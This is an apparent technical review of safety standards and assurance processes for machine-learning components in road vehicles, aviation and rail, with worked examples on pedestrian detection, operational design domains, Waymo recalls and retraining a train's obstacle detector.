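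A sum of 6 or less gives "QM" (quality management), meaning the hazard needs no safety integrity level. A needless emergency stop on a motorway might score 3, 4 and 3, which would require level D.

ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of this first decision. If a hazard can cause injury and people cannot simply avoid it (S and C both above 0), engineers must assess the remaining risk. They may then accept that risk if, for example, the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. A rare hazard may therefore still need assessment under ISO 21448 even if the other analysis excludes it.

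### Pedestrian detection through the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 starts after the hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the two older standards. Suppose this analysis has produced a requirement for the whole car: at speeds up to 50 km/h (an invented figure), it must stop before hitting a pedestrian in its path.

Developers first derive safety requirements for the AI system. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

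d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 19 metres. The network might therefore have to report at least 99.9 percent of pedestrians before they are 19 metres away. Developers also have to define the inputs for which this must hold, such as night, rain, wheelchair users and children partly hidden behind parked cars. The evidence at this step is a written trail from the hazard to the number and the conditions.

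Justifying the 99.9 percent is the hard part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's tolerable risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A developer would need to know how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision, which depends on traffic, speed and what the pedestrian does.

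Developers next choose the type of model and the measures around it. If no camera network can reach 99.9 percent at night, they can add radar or restrict the conditions in which the function operates. They then need evidence that the measure works where the camera doesn't, for instance that the radar detects the pedestrians the camera misses.

Data have their own lifecycle within the larger one. Developers write requirements for the dataset, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. At several points, they analyse how its deficiencies could cause harm. For the pedestrian detector, a dataset requirement might set a minimum number of partly hidden children at night. The design would specify the cities and cameras to use for recording them. Verification checks the counts and labels, while validation checks whether the recordings resemble the roads where the cars will drive. During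 maintenance, developers might add recordings of people riding a new kind of scooter.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, stress that every AI safety requirement needs matching dataset requirements and that every dataset requirement must trace back to a safety requirement. They say the data guidance applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. They don't list reinforcement learning, so a team that uses it to train a driving policy gets less help from the guidance.

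In verification and validation, developers test the model alone, then the AI system with its pre- and post-processing, and finally the system in the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable methods, including statistical tests, noise added to the inputs, and searches that use the model's gradients to find inputs on which it fails. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than 0.1 percent of pedestrians, testers need about 3/0.001 = 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian count as one encounter. If the claim has to hold separately for rainy nights, testers need another 3,000 encounters in those conditions. Simulation can supply some of the encounters, but only after developers have shown that its results agree with real data.

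Engineers use safety analysis to decide what to change after a failed test. If the network often misses people in wheelchairs, for example, they estimate how dangerous this is and look for the root cause. The definition of the inputs may have omitted wheelchairs, the dataset may have contained too few, or the network may shrink images so much that low figures disappear. Developers return to a different earlier step for each cause. For the analysis, engineers can use established techniques such as fault trees, which trace a failure back through its possible causes.

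For cars already on the road, ISO lists field data collection, evaluation of the risks found, countermeasures, and a sequence of retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues report that developers must have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to service. For pedestrian detection, the field data might include every emergency stop and every case in which the driver braked before the system did.

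*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a runtime monitor for this phase. FAME can trigger a move to a safe state, and it logs violations of its formal specifications so that developers can improve the model. The paper links these logs to the operational monitoring clauses of ISO/PAS 8800. Such a monitor finds only the failures that its specification describes, so it complements field data but cannot replace them.

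An assurance argument, a safety case for the AI system, combines the evidence from all these steps, and developers re-evaluate it periodically during operation. BSI, the British standards body, said an early draft addressed all phases of development and deployment. The published version has no clause on retirement.

### Published applications

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm applied the standards to hands-off driving, a Level 2 feature that steers the car while the driver watches the road. The feature is meant only for motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. The car offers to take over the steering, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

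Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated the scenario 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability, which sums to 6 and gives a result of QM. They also reasoned that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability require an assessment of the remaining risk. They concluded that a QM rating does not exempt an AI component from safety analysis. This is convincing, especially because if they had judged such roads to be one step more common, the sum would have been 7 and the feature would have needed level A.

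For the rest of the example, the Qualcomm team assumed the remaining risk was too high and derived nine requirements for the software that decides whether the car is in its permitted area. The software must combine GPS, camera and radar, and its accuracy must fall by less than 1 percent when GPS is off by 5 metres. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

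Such a list is still far from a finished safety argument. One requirement is that at least 99 percent of classifications are correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the software classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 percent would allow 1,800 errors, so only the second limit matters. At 100 km/h, that limit still permits one error per 1,000 kilometres. The paper's example of a target for the whole vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres, which would require that no more than one error in a thousand causes such an event. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that developers could check this by measuring error rates in tests, and raise the confidence threshold if the risk is too high. They present the derivation as a proof of concept and report no tests.

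Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, covered testing in more depth, using a simpler function. They examined how an independent assessor could judge an AI component that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can release gas into the passenger compartment or, in extreme cases, make the battery overheat uncontrollably. The design adds a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates from the AI.

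The team treated the estimator as a sensor. They took the measures that ISO 26262 lists against sensor failures, such as a reading that sticks or drifts, and assigned each one to the monitor or to the AI component. Conventional tests cover the measures assigned to the monitor, and the ISO/PAS 8800 process covers the rest. For the AI component, they ran fault injection experiments, disturbing the sensor inputs to see how the estimate would respond. This case shows that the boundary between the standards is workable in practice, at least for a function that takes a few numerical inputs and doesn't have to interpret a street scene.

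The documents cover large language models less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines two problems with using these models in vehicles, and finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete on both. The first problem is value alignment, which means whether a model acts in line with human intentions and values. Alignment depends partly on the company that trained the model and partly on the carmaker. The second is latency, the time a model takes to respond. In the pedestrian example, every extra half second of delay adds 7 metres to the stopping distance.

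### UL 4600 and the freedom it leaves

Penny, Eaton and colleagues, in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, explain two styles of safety rule with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge. A goal-based rule requires that people do not fall off, but does not specify how to prevent it. UL 4600 is goal-based. Its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's article *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

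The standard contains long lists of "prompt elements", topics that a developer must consider when writing the safety case. According to the scope published by UL (2023), they range from collecting design data through testing, maintenance and updates to retirement. Developers may exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but they must argue that the exclusion is safe. If a robotaxi is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case must still cover unforecast snow. The developer might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and that such stops will be too rare at that location to create an unacceptable risk.

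UL 4600 excludes how well human drivers supervise a vehicle, so an emergency brake in an ordinary car is largely outside its scope. It also excludes battery management, the function that RISE studied. But UL's *Intent and key principles* extends the standard beyond cars to autonomous machines in mining and agriculture and to light drones.

Koopman has outlined a two-part argument that a robotaxi will avoid pedestrians, as reported in UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). The car steers around pedestrians it has detected, and it stops if it can't. Both parts depend on detection, so the safety case needs a further argument about pedestrians the car fails to see. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft that went to a vote required developers to support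 a claim about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The draft did not prescribe how to test perception.

Critics see this freedom as the standard's main weakness. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) objects that UL 4600 provides no benchmarks for road tests and no criteria for safety or performance. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), written for railways, notes that the standard recommends no specific technologies or methods. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that whoever writes the safety case must also define what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting different rates of failure to detect pedestrians.

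Koopman replies in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a standard without required technologies or designs cannot lock developers into outdated ones. He also expected a new edition every year or two. The first three editions appeared in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still the most recent. This gap supports his argument against requiring specific techniques, because a standard with fixed techniques from early 2023 would by now give poor advice on large language models. But he does not explain how a small company without its own research department should choose techniques, or how an assessor should tell a good choice from a bad one.

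UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the developer and mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. Developers do not have to publish the safety case, so outsiders learn little about how companies use the standard.

Research on how to build such cases is easier to find. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a template developed at the University of Warwick with the self-driving company Wayve. The template divides the argument into requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment. Within each part, developers examine six possible sources of problems, such as people, machines and measurement, and record objections that could defeat a claim. The case study covers end-to-end driving, in which one learned system turns sensor data into driving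 decisions, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector to which developers could assign the 99.9 percent target. Chen and colleagues consider these systems difficult to justify by compliance with standards alone.

### Revisions under way

ISO gives much the same reason as Koopman for not setting detailed requirements in ISO/PAS 8800: AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. ISO now seems to be planning a compromise. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and registered the first two parts of a successor series in October. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and a lifecycle for any kind of AI, and later parts will cover the details of particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO could then replace an outdated part without revising the others.

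Two further projects, both begun in June 2026, address the lack of techniques and examples more directly. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

### Waymo's recalls and the operation phase

Among the events considered here, the fullest public record covers problems in service with the robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. The company reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. Its recalls, mostly software updates, show how hard it can be to find and fix a hazard after release.

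In November 2025, Waymo updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, once while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more violations after the update, and Waymo announced a recall. A year later, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The later violations show that the update did not eliminate the hazard, which re-validation should have revealed. They do not show that the update made the cars worse, because the count does not include how many school buses the cars met before and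 after it.

Waymo can restrict where its cars drive much faster than it can change how they drive. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026 and that the company tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day. On 8 May, a car collided with another vehicle after losing sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop. Waymo finished distributing the update for that problem six months later, on 6 November.

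Restricting where a self-driving car may operate reduces risk only while the restriction is in force. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways after at least 13 had entered closed construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By October the cars were on freeways again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Nobody was hurt in these later incidents, but they show that a return to service needs the same scrutiny as a first release.

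### Phases covered

The ISO documents mostly tell developers how to set limits for their own project rather than providing them. This is graded "guidance" in the table where the documents also give developers a way to check whether they have met those limits. A stricter reader could lower those grades to "named". UL 4600 names every phase, including retirement, but gets no higher grade because it lacks techniques and pass marks. Waymo's recalls do not count as a demonstration of either approach, because US law requires recalls whichever standard a company follows.

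| Phase | ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Demonstrated for hands-off driving, using the two older standards | Named |
| Requirements and architecture | Demonstrated for hands-off driving, but only on paper | Named |
| Data | Guided | Named |
| Model design and training | Named; examples of measures, but no pass mark for a trained model | Named |
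| Verification and validation | Demonstrated by robustness tests on a battery-charge estimator | Named |
| Integration and release | Guided | Named |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Guided | Named |
| Retirement | Named, in ISO 26262 only | Named |

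## Aviation: learning assurance and defined operating conditions

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that a design is safe before it enters service, whereas Waymo fixed several hazards by recall when its cars were already carrying passengers. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept DO-178C as the way to show that airborne software is sound, but neither considers it enough for a component that has learned its behaviour from data.

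### DO-178C and traceable code

Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft in flight gets too slow. Under DO-178C, engineers refine this requirement until a programmer can write a line such as "if airspeed is below the limit and the wheels are off the ground, sound the warning". They link each requirement to its code and tests, and link the code back to the requirement so that they can find code that no requirement calls for.

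The standard's rules for test coverage serve the same purpose. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition (here the airspeed and the wheels) can change the decision's outcome on its own. If tests based on the requirements never reach some of the code, then a requirement or a test is missing, or the code does something unwanted.

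Requirements tracing and code coverage cannot reveal unwanted functions in a trained network, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements and one test covers all its code, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. If a network had learned to treat dark clouds as terrain, for example, that function would sit in the same weights as the wanted one, and tracing would not expose it.

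SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing aerospace standards with the way developers build learned models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. DO-178C, for example, still applies to the code that runs the network on the aircraft, but it provides no way to judge the learned parameters that the code reads.

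### What learning assurance checks

EASA's approach moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency said the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen. It proposed "learning assurance", which is planned work to provide enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and tolerate disturbances.

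In a joint report, EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean worked out the learning assurance process by extending the V-model to a W, which is two Vs side by side. The first V goes down from system requirements to data and training, then up to verification of the trained model at the middle peak. The second goes down to putting the model on the aircraft's computer, then up through tests of the whole system.

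The example below is based on Daedalean's camera system, which Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes as helping the single pilot of a light aircraft spot other traffic, from birds to helicopters. The details of the example are invented, but the checks are the ones Bezzecchi and colleagues list from EASA's guidance.

In data management, developers state in advance how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the images must be, and then verify the images against those requirements. For example, they might require a minimum number of images showing gliders against snow. They keep training, validation and test images separate. They also document each step from the raw recordings to each version of the model, so that anyone investigating why the model missed a glider can find out which images it was trained on.

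For training, developers choose performance measures and record the hardware and software libraries they used. To argue that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model, they must also qualify those tools by showing they can be trusted for the purpose. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the resulting frozen model.

Model verification uses independent data, along with noise and unusual conditions. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on known ones. The simplest bound applies to a finished model tested on n independent examples. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ when claiming that the true error rate is no more than ε above the measured one, developers need

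n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 15,000 test examples for a margin of one percentage point and 1.5 million for a margin of a tenth of a point. It also assumes that the test examples come from the same conditions as the flights, so the bound is reliable only if the description of where the aircraft will fly is accurate.

Finally, developers check the deployed model. They document every conversion between the training computer and the aircraft's processor, and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that testing the software and hardware items separately cannot show this, so engineers have to compare the trained and deployed models after integration. If the company later changes the processor, it must analyse which earlier results still hold.

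For many of these objectives, developers have to find a suitable technique themselves. EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, was meant to supply some. Its *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project* presented a first framework for most of the learning steps in the W, with trials planned in air traffic control, maintenance and airworthiness.

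### Autonomy and criticality

How far EASA's guidance reaches depends on two separate scales. The first is autonomy. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels:

- Level 0: the AI gathers or analyses information and has no link to decisions.
- Level 1: it assists a person who decides.
- Level 2: it makes decisions or acts under human oversight.
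- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) is the main text on learning assurance and covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human user present.

The other scale is the A-to-E grade, which depends on how bad a failure would be. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at grade A or B, whatever their autonomy. It also does not allow a model a lower grade for being a small part of a larger system. A Level 1 advisory system could therefore be too critical to approve if pilots had no other way to notice its mistakes.

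The amount of testing required supports this limit. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" one, which corresponds to level C, less than about once in 100,000. By the rule T ≈ 3/λ, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show the first rate and 300,000 to show the second, which a good simulator might deliver.

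### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Learning assurance requires an operational design domain (ODD) to judge whether the data are complete. An ODD contains parameter ranges, such as minimum and maximum altitude, and relations between parameters, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to specify.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order and calculate the ODD from records of past operation. The team works at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and has published its tool, autoSAFE, as open source. The method has six steps:

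1. Sort the records into conditions that belong in the ODD and, if there are any, conditions that do not. Set aside some of the first group for step 6.
2. Merge near-duplicates, so that an hour of steady cruise does not count as thousands of separate conditions.
3. Place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each remaining record. For record i it gives any condition x the score aᵢ(x) = exp(−rᵢ²/2), where rᵢ is the distance from x to the record in kernel widths.
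4. Combine the scores into one "affinity", α(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x))(1 − a₂(x)) … (1 − a_N(x)).
5. Find the excluded record with the highest affinity and shrink the kernel that contributes most to it. Repeat until no excluded record exceeds a chosen ceiling.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold ζ, such that a new condition of the same kind has at most a chosen probability of falling below it. The ODD is every x with α(x) ≥ ζ.

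A condition one kernel width from a single record scores 0.61. With two records at that distance it scores 0.85, and with six, 0.996. The method therefore treats a condition as familiar if several known conditions surround it.

The width of the kernels determines how far the ODD extends beyond the records. Christensen and colleagues set the maximum width to the median distance between a record and its nearest neighbour, multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of records. With 622,110 records, the maximum is about 3.7 times the median distance. Isolated records get much narrower kernels, so the ODD covers small gaps where records are dense but stays close to a lone record, which might be an error.

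### The collision-avoidance example

The aviation test used two experimental parts of ACAS X, a system under development that warns pilots of other aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. The vertical part uses quantities such as relative altitude and climb rates, and the horizontal part uses the other aircraft's distance and direction. Christensen and colleagues built the vertical ODD from 622,110 states and the horizontal one from 385,925. Because the true ODD was already known for both parts, they could check each result against it with a million test points.

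They set the threshold so that at most 10 percent of new states like the recorded ones would fall outside.

| Result at this threshold | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ζ | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted points that belong to the true ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Same share if every test point were accepted | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Points of the true ODD that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

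The derived ODD almost never included conditions outside the true ODD, but it missed 41 percent of the valid test points in the vertical case and 54 percent in the horizontal one. The 10 percent limit did not prevent this because it applies only to conditions resembling the records, and the records contained no data from large parts of the true ODD. The researchers placed half of the test points close to recorded states, so the method probably missed an even larger share of the true ODD.

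A second experiment tested the exclusion step. The researchers declared one region of the vertical system's domain forbidden, built the ODD from 20,000 records outside it, and used the 62,192 records inside it as exclusions. The correction took 4,389 steps and changed 235 kernels. On new points from the forbidden region, the method wrongly accepted 0.55 percent, compared with 4.2 percent without the exclusions. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the records, wrongly accepted 54.7 percent, which makes it a poor way to describe an ODD with a hole in it.

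The default kernel width worked badly on a sparse artificial example with five dimensions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3 percent of their combined volume, compared with up to 59 percent with a narrower kernel. Developers with few records and many parameters would have to check the width themselves.

A more basic limit is that the method finds where operation has taken place, whether or not it was safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the ODD, and they present the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. The method can also make validation circular. EASA wants developers to show that their training data cover the ODD. If they derived the ODD from the same data, the check would pass almost automatically, even if the data included no flights in snow. The method is more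 convincing when the ODD comes from independent records of operation, or when experts compare it with their own list of conditions and ask about the differences.

Christensen and colleagues also propose monitoring the affinity in flight and giving a warning when it begins to fall, but they did not test this use against a shift between development and operation. The National Academies caution that errors in any learned perception that such a monitor relies on carry over to the monitor. This matters less for altitudes and climb rates than for fog, which has to be recognised from camera images.

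### Rules and approvals in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Until then, EASA handles applications through special conditions agreed for each project.

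The joint process standard, which SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. It treats one or more models and their data processing as a single "machine learning constituent", and adds a learning process between the existing system standards and DO-178C. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still being resolved. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may not have worked examples.

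The FAA starts from individual projects, agreeing with each applicant on how to show compliance and recording the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a case from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Collins used a small neural network to replace a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's ODD, data, training and test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper to accept this kind of evidence.

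The FAA also objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of the process and still train a poor model. But as the flight-hour figures show, testing the finished model cannot reveal the rarest failures, so regulators would probably need both kinds of evidence above level C.

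In FAA-funded research, Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at GE Aerospace, take another approach, based on "overarching properties". Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system produces it, and that anything else in the system is harmless. The third property is the hardest to show for a network, for the same reason that backward tracing fails. None of this is general policy yet, and FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

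There is little evidence of completed approvals. The Collins issue paper establishes what evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not approve a product. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, the avionics company Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval of PilotEye, which uses Daedalean's traffic detector. Warwick wrote that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

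### Which kinds of learning are admitted

The three bodies largely agree on learning methods. EASA will initially accept only supervised learning done offline, before the model enters service. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 has the same limit and goes no higher than level C. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and intends to approve the frozen kind first.

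Reinforcement learning is closer to being accepted than online learning because developers can train an agent in a simulator and then freeze it, so regulators would still have a fixed model to examine. EASA's proposed third issue covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. EUROCAE plans to report by mid-2027 on what its standard would need for reinforcement learning.

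None of the three approaches covers online learning, which excludes, for example, a controller that relearns in flight how to steer a damaged aircraft. Developers can still improve a model by collecting data from service, retraining it on the ground and submitting the new version. Each new version then goes through at least part of the W-shaped process again. In the meantime, the old version keeps flying with any weakness the data revealed.

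### Phases covered

EASA's guidance and the draft standard share the W-shaped process, so they share grades in the table. As with the ISO documents for road vehicles, the grade "guided" includes phases in which developers set their own limits and then check them. The Collins case does not count as a demonstration because Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the types of evidence but give no results.

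| Phase | Depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Demonstrated for the ODD only | Collision-avoidance example; hazard analysis stays with the conventional standards |
| Requirements and architecture | Guided | Requirements for the learned component, checked for correctness and completeness |
| Data | Guided | Quality requirements set in advance and verified |
| Model design and training | Guided for supervised learning | Chosen performance measures and a generalisation bound |
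| Verification and validation | Guided | Independent test data and robustness tests |
| Integration and release | Guided | Comparison of the deployed model with the trained one |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Named | Data recording, monitoring for drift and analysis of changes, without a pass mark |
| Retirement | Not covered | The W ends with verification of the whole system |

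## Rail: joining development and operation for a driverless train

Aviation regulators expect developers to submit a frozen model, and to submit it again after retraining. Rail companies have handled conventional software in much the same way, with months or years between updates because reassessment takes so long. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, by Marc Zeller and colleagues at Siemens, argues that learned models will need updates more often, because operators will find faults in service, the surroundings of a line will change, and new laws may require extra tests. It therefore proposes a loop in which developers use data from running trains to produce a new model, and update the safety case with each one.

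The process is meant for a regional train with no staff on board, which rail engineers call grade of automation 4. Some metros already run without drivers, but on routes that keep people and vehicles off the track. A regional line has level crossings and fallen trees, so the train needs a substitute for the driver's eyes, and the authors assume this will involve machine learning. The process comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to DIN's *Safe.trAIn*.

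### Three strands and their exchange points

System engineers work through nine stages. They describe the operational design domain (ODD), specify the system, refine its architecture, write the conventional software and combine it with the machine-learning model. They test the result in simulation, on the train's hardware and on the track before it enters operation. Meanwhile, machine-learning developers prepare data, then design, train and verify the model. The safety engineers' six stages depend on results from both groups.

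| Safety stage | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | The ODD and intended use | Safety goals, which become system requirements |
| Failure and deficiency analysis | The architecture, first in outline and then in detail | Causes of each hazard and more detailed requirements |
| Safety concept design | The detailed design, including the type of model | Requirements for each part, and the structure of the safety argument |
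| Safety case development | Results from model verification, simulation, hardware tests and field tests | A safety case with its evidence attached |
| Safety assessment | The safety case | An independent judgement, needed before release |
| Runtime monitoring and data collection | Data from trains in service | New situations and examples for the next round |

The third stage shows why the strands have to run side by side. A neural network needs a different safety argument from a simpler model, so if developers change the type of model late in the project, the safety engineers have to rewrite the argument.

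Zeller and colleagues analyze failures with fault trees that include weak performance as well as broken parts, a concern they take from ISO 21448. Field tests start in "shadow mode", where the new software processes real sensor data but does not control the train. If it does well, engineers connect it to the brakes and test again.

### A target of one miss in a hundred

The 2023 process sets no pass thresholds, and the paper describing it lists the choice of metrics as an open problem. The safe.trAIn project later set an overall target by comparison with a human driver, because European rail law allows developers to justify a risk by comparing it with that of a system already in use. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, gives the limit as a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss at most one in a hundred of the obstacles it should detect. This is the strict end of SIL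 1 on the IEC 61508 scale.

The relevant obstacles are people on the track and objects heavy enough to injure passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks and cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the limit, testers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so testers would have to stage or simulate most of these encounters.

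The limit applies to the whole perception system, which combines AI and conventional detectors that use cameras and laser scanners. Two detectors that each missed 10 percent of obstacles would together miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent. But fog can impair both at once, so developers have to measure the combined miss rate instead of multiplying the individual rates.

### Worked example: a shopping trolley on the line

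safe.trAIn tested a way to detect new types of obstacle, such as the trolleys people might push across a regional line if a supermarket opened beside it. PROWL, a monitor developed by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, compares parts of an image with stored features of every object in the ODD and marks any part that matches none of them. In Zeller's examples, it marked a shopping trolley. It can also mark a person in an unusual pose, so someone has to look at the recordings before concluding that a new type of obstacle has appeared.

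The train brakes when it meets the unknown object and stores the sensor data. System engineers then add trolleys to the ODD, and safety engineers consider what could happen if the train failed to detect one. They might decide that an empty trolley is too light to hurt passengers and that a person pushing one is still a person on the track, so the hazard analysis needs no new hazard. But the trolley hides the person's legs, so they add "trolley hides part of a person" to the failure analysis as a new cause.

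The machine-learning developers collect and label images of people with trolleys, keep some of the images out of training, and retrain the network without changing its design. Even if the new model detects 99.5 percent of these people, it may no longer detect others, such as track workers in the rain.

Zeller and colleagues ask how assessors could reuse earlier results after a change, but do not answer the question. For this example, much of the answer follows from what each piece of evidence depends on.

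| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goals and the 1 percent limit | Keep | They do not depend on the model, and the analysis found no new hazard |
| ODD and failure analysis | Extend | Trolleys are new, and so is one cause of failure |
| Unit tests of conventional software | Keep | The code is the same |
| Label checks on the old images | Keep | The images and labels are the same |
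| Checks on the new images and on the balance of the whole dataset | Produce | The dataset has changed |
| Model accuracy and robustness | Produce again, for old and new scenes | The weights have changed |
| Response time on the train's computer | Confirm with a short test | A network of the same design should take about as long |
| Simulation, hardware and field tests of perception | Produce again | They depend on the model's output |
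| Tests of the unknown-object monitor | Produce again | Its stored features now include trolleys |

Developers have to discard the old test results, but they can keep the test scenes, and software can rerun most of them overnight. Rerunning them could save more time than any other part of the process. However, if developers repeatedly choose between models by their scores on the same scenes, the scores gradually become too optimistic, so each round also needs some previously unused scenes.

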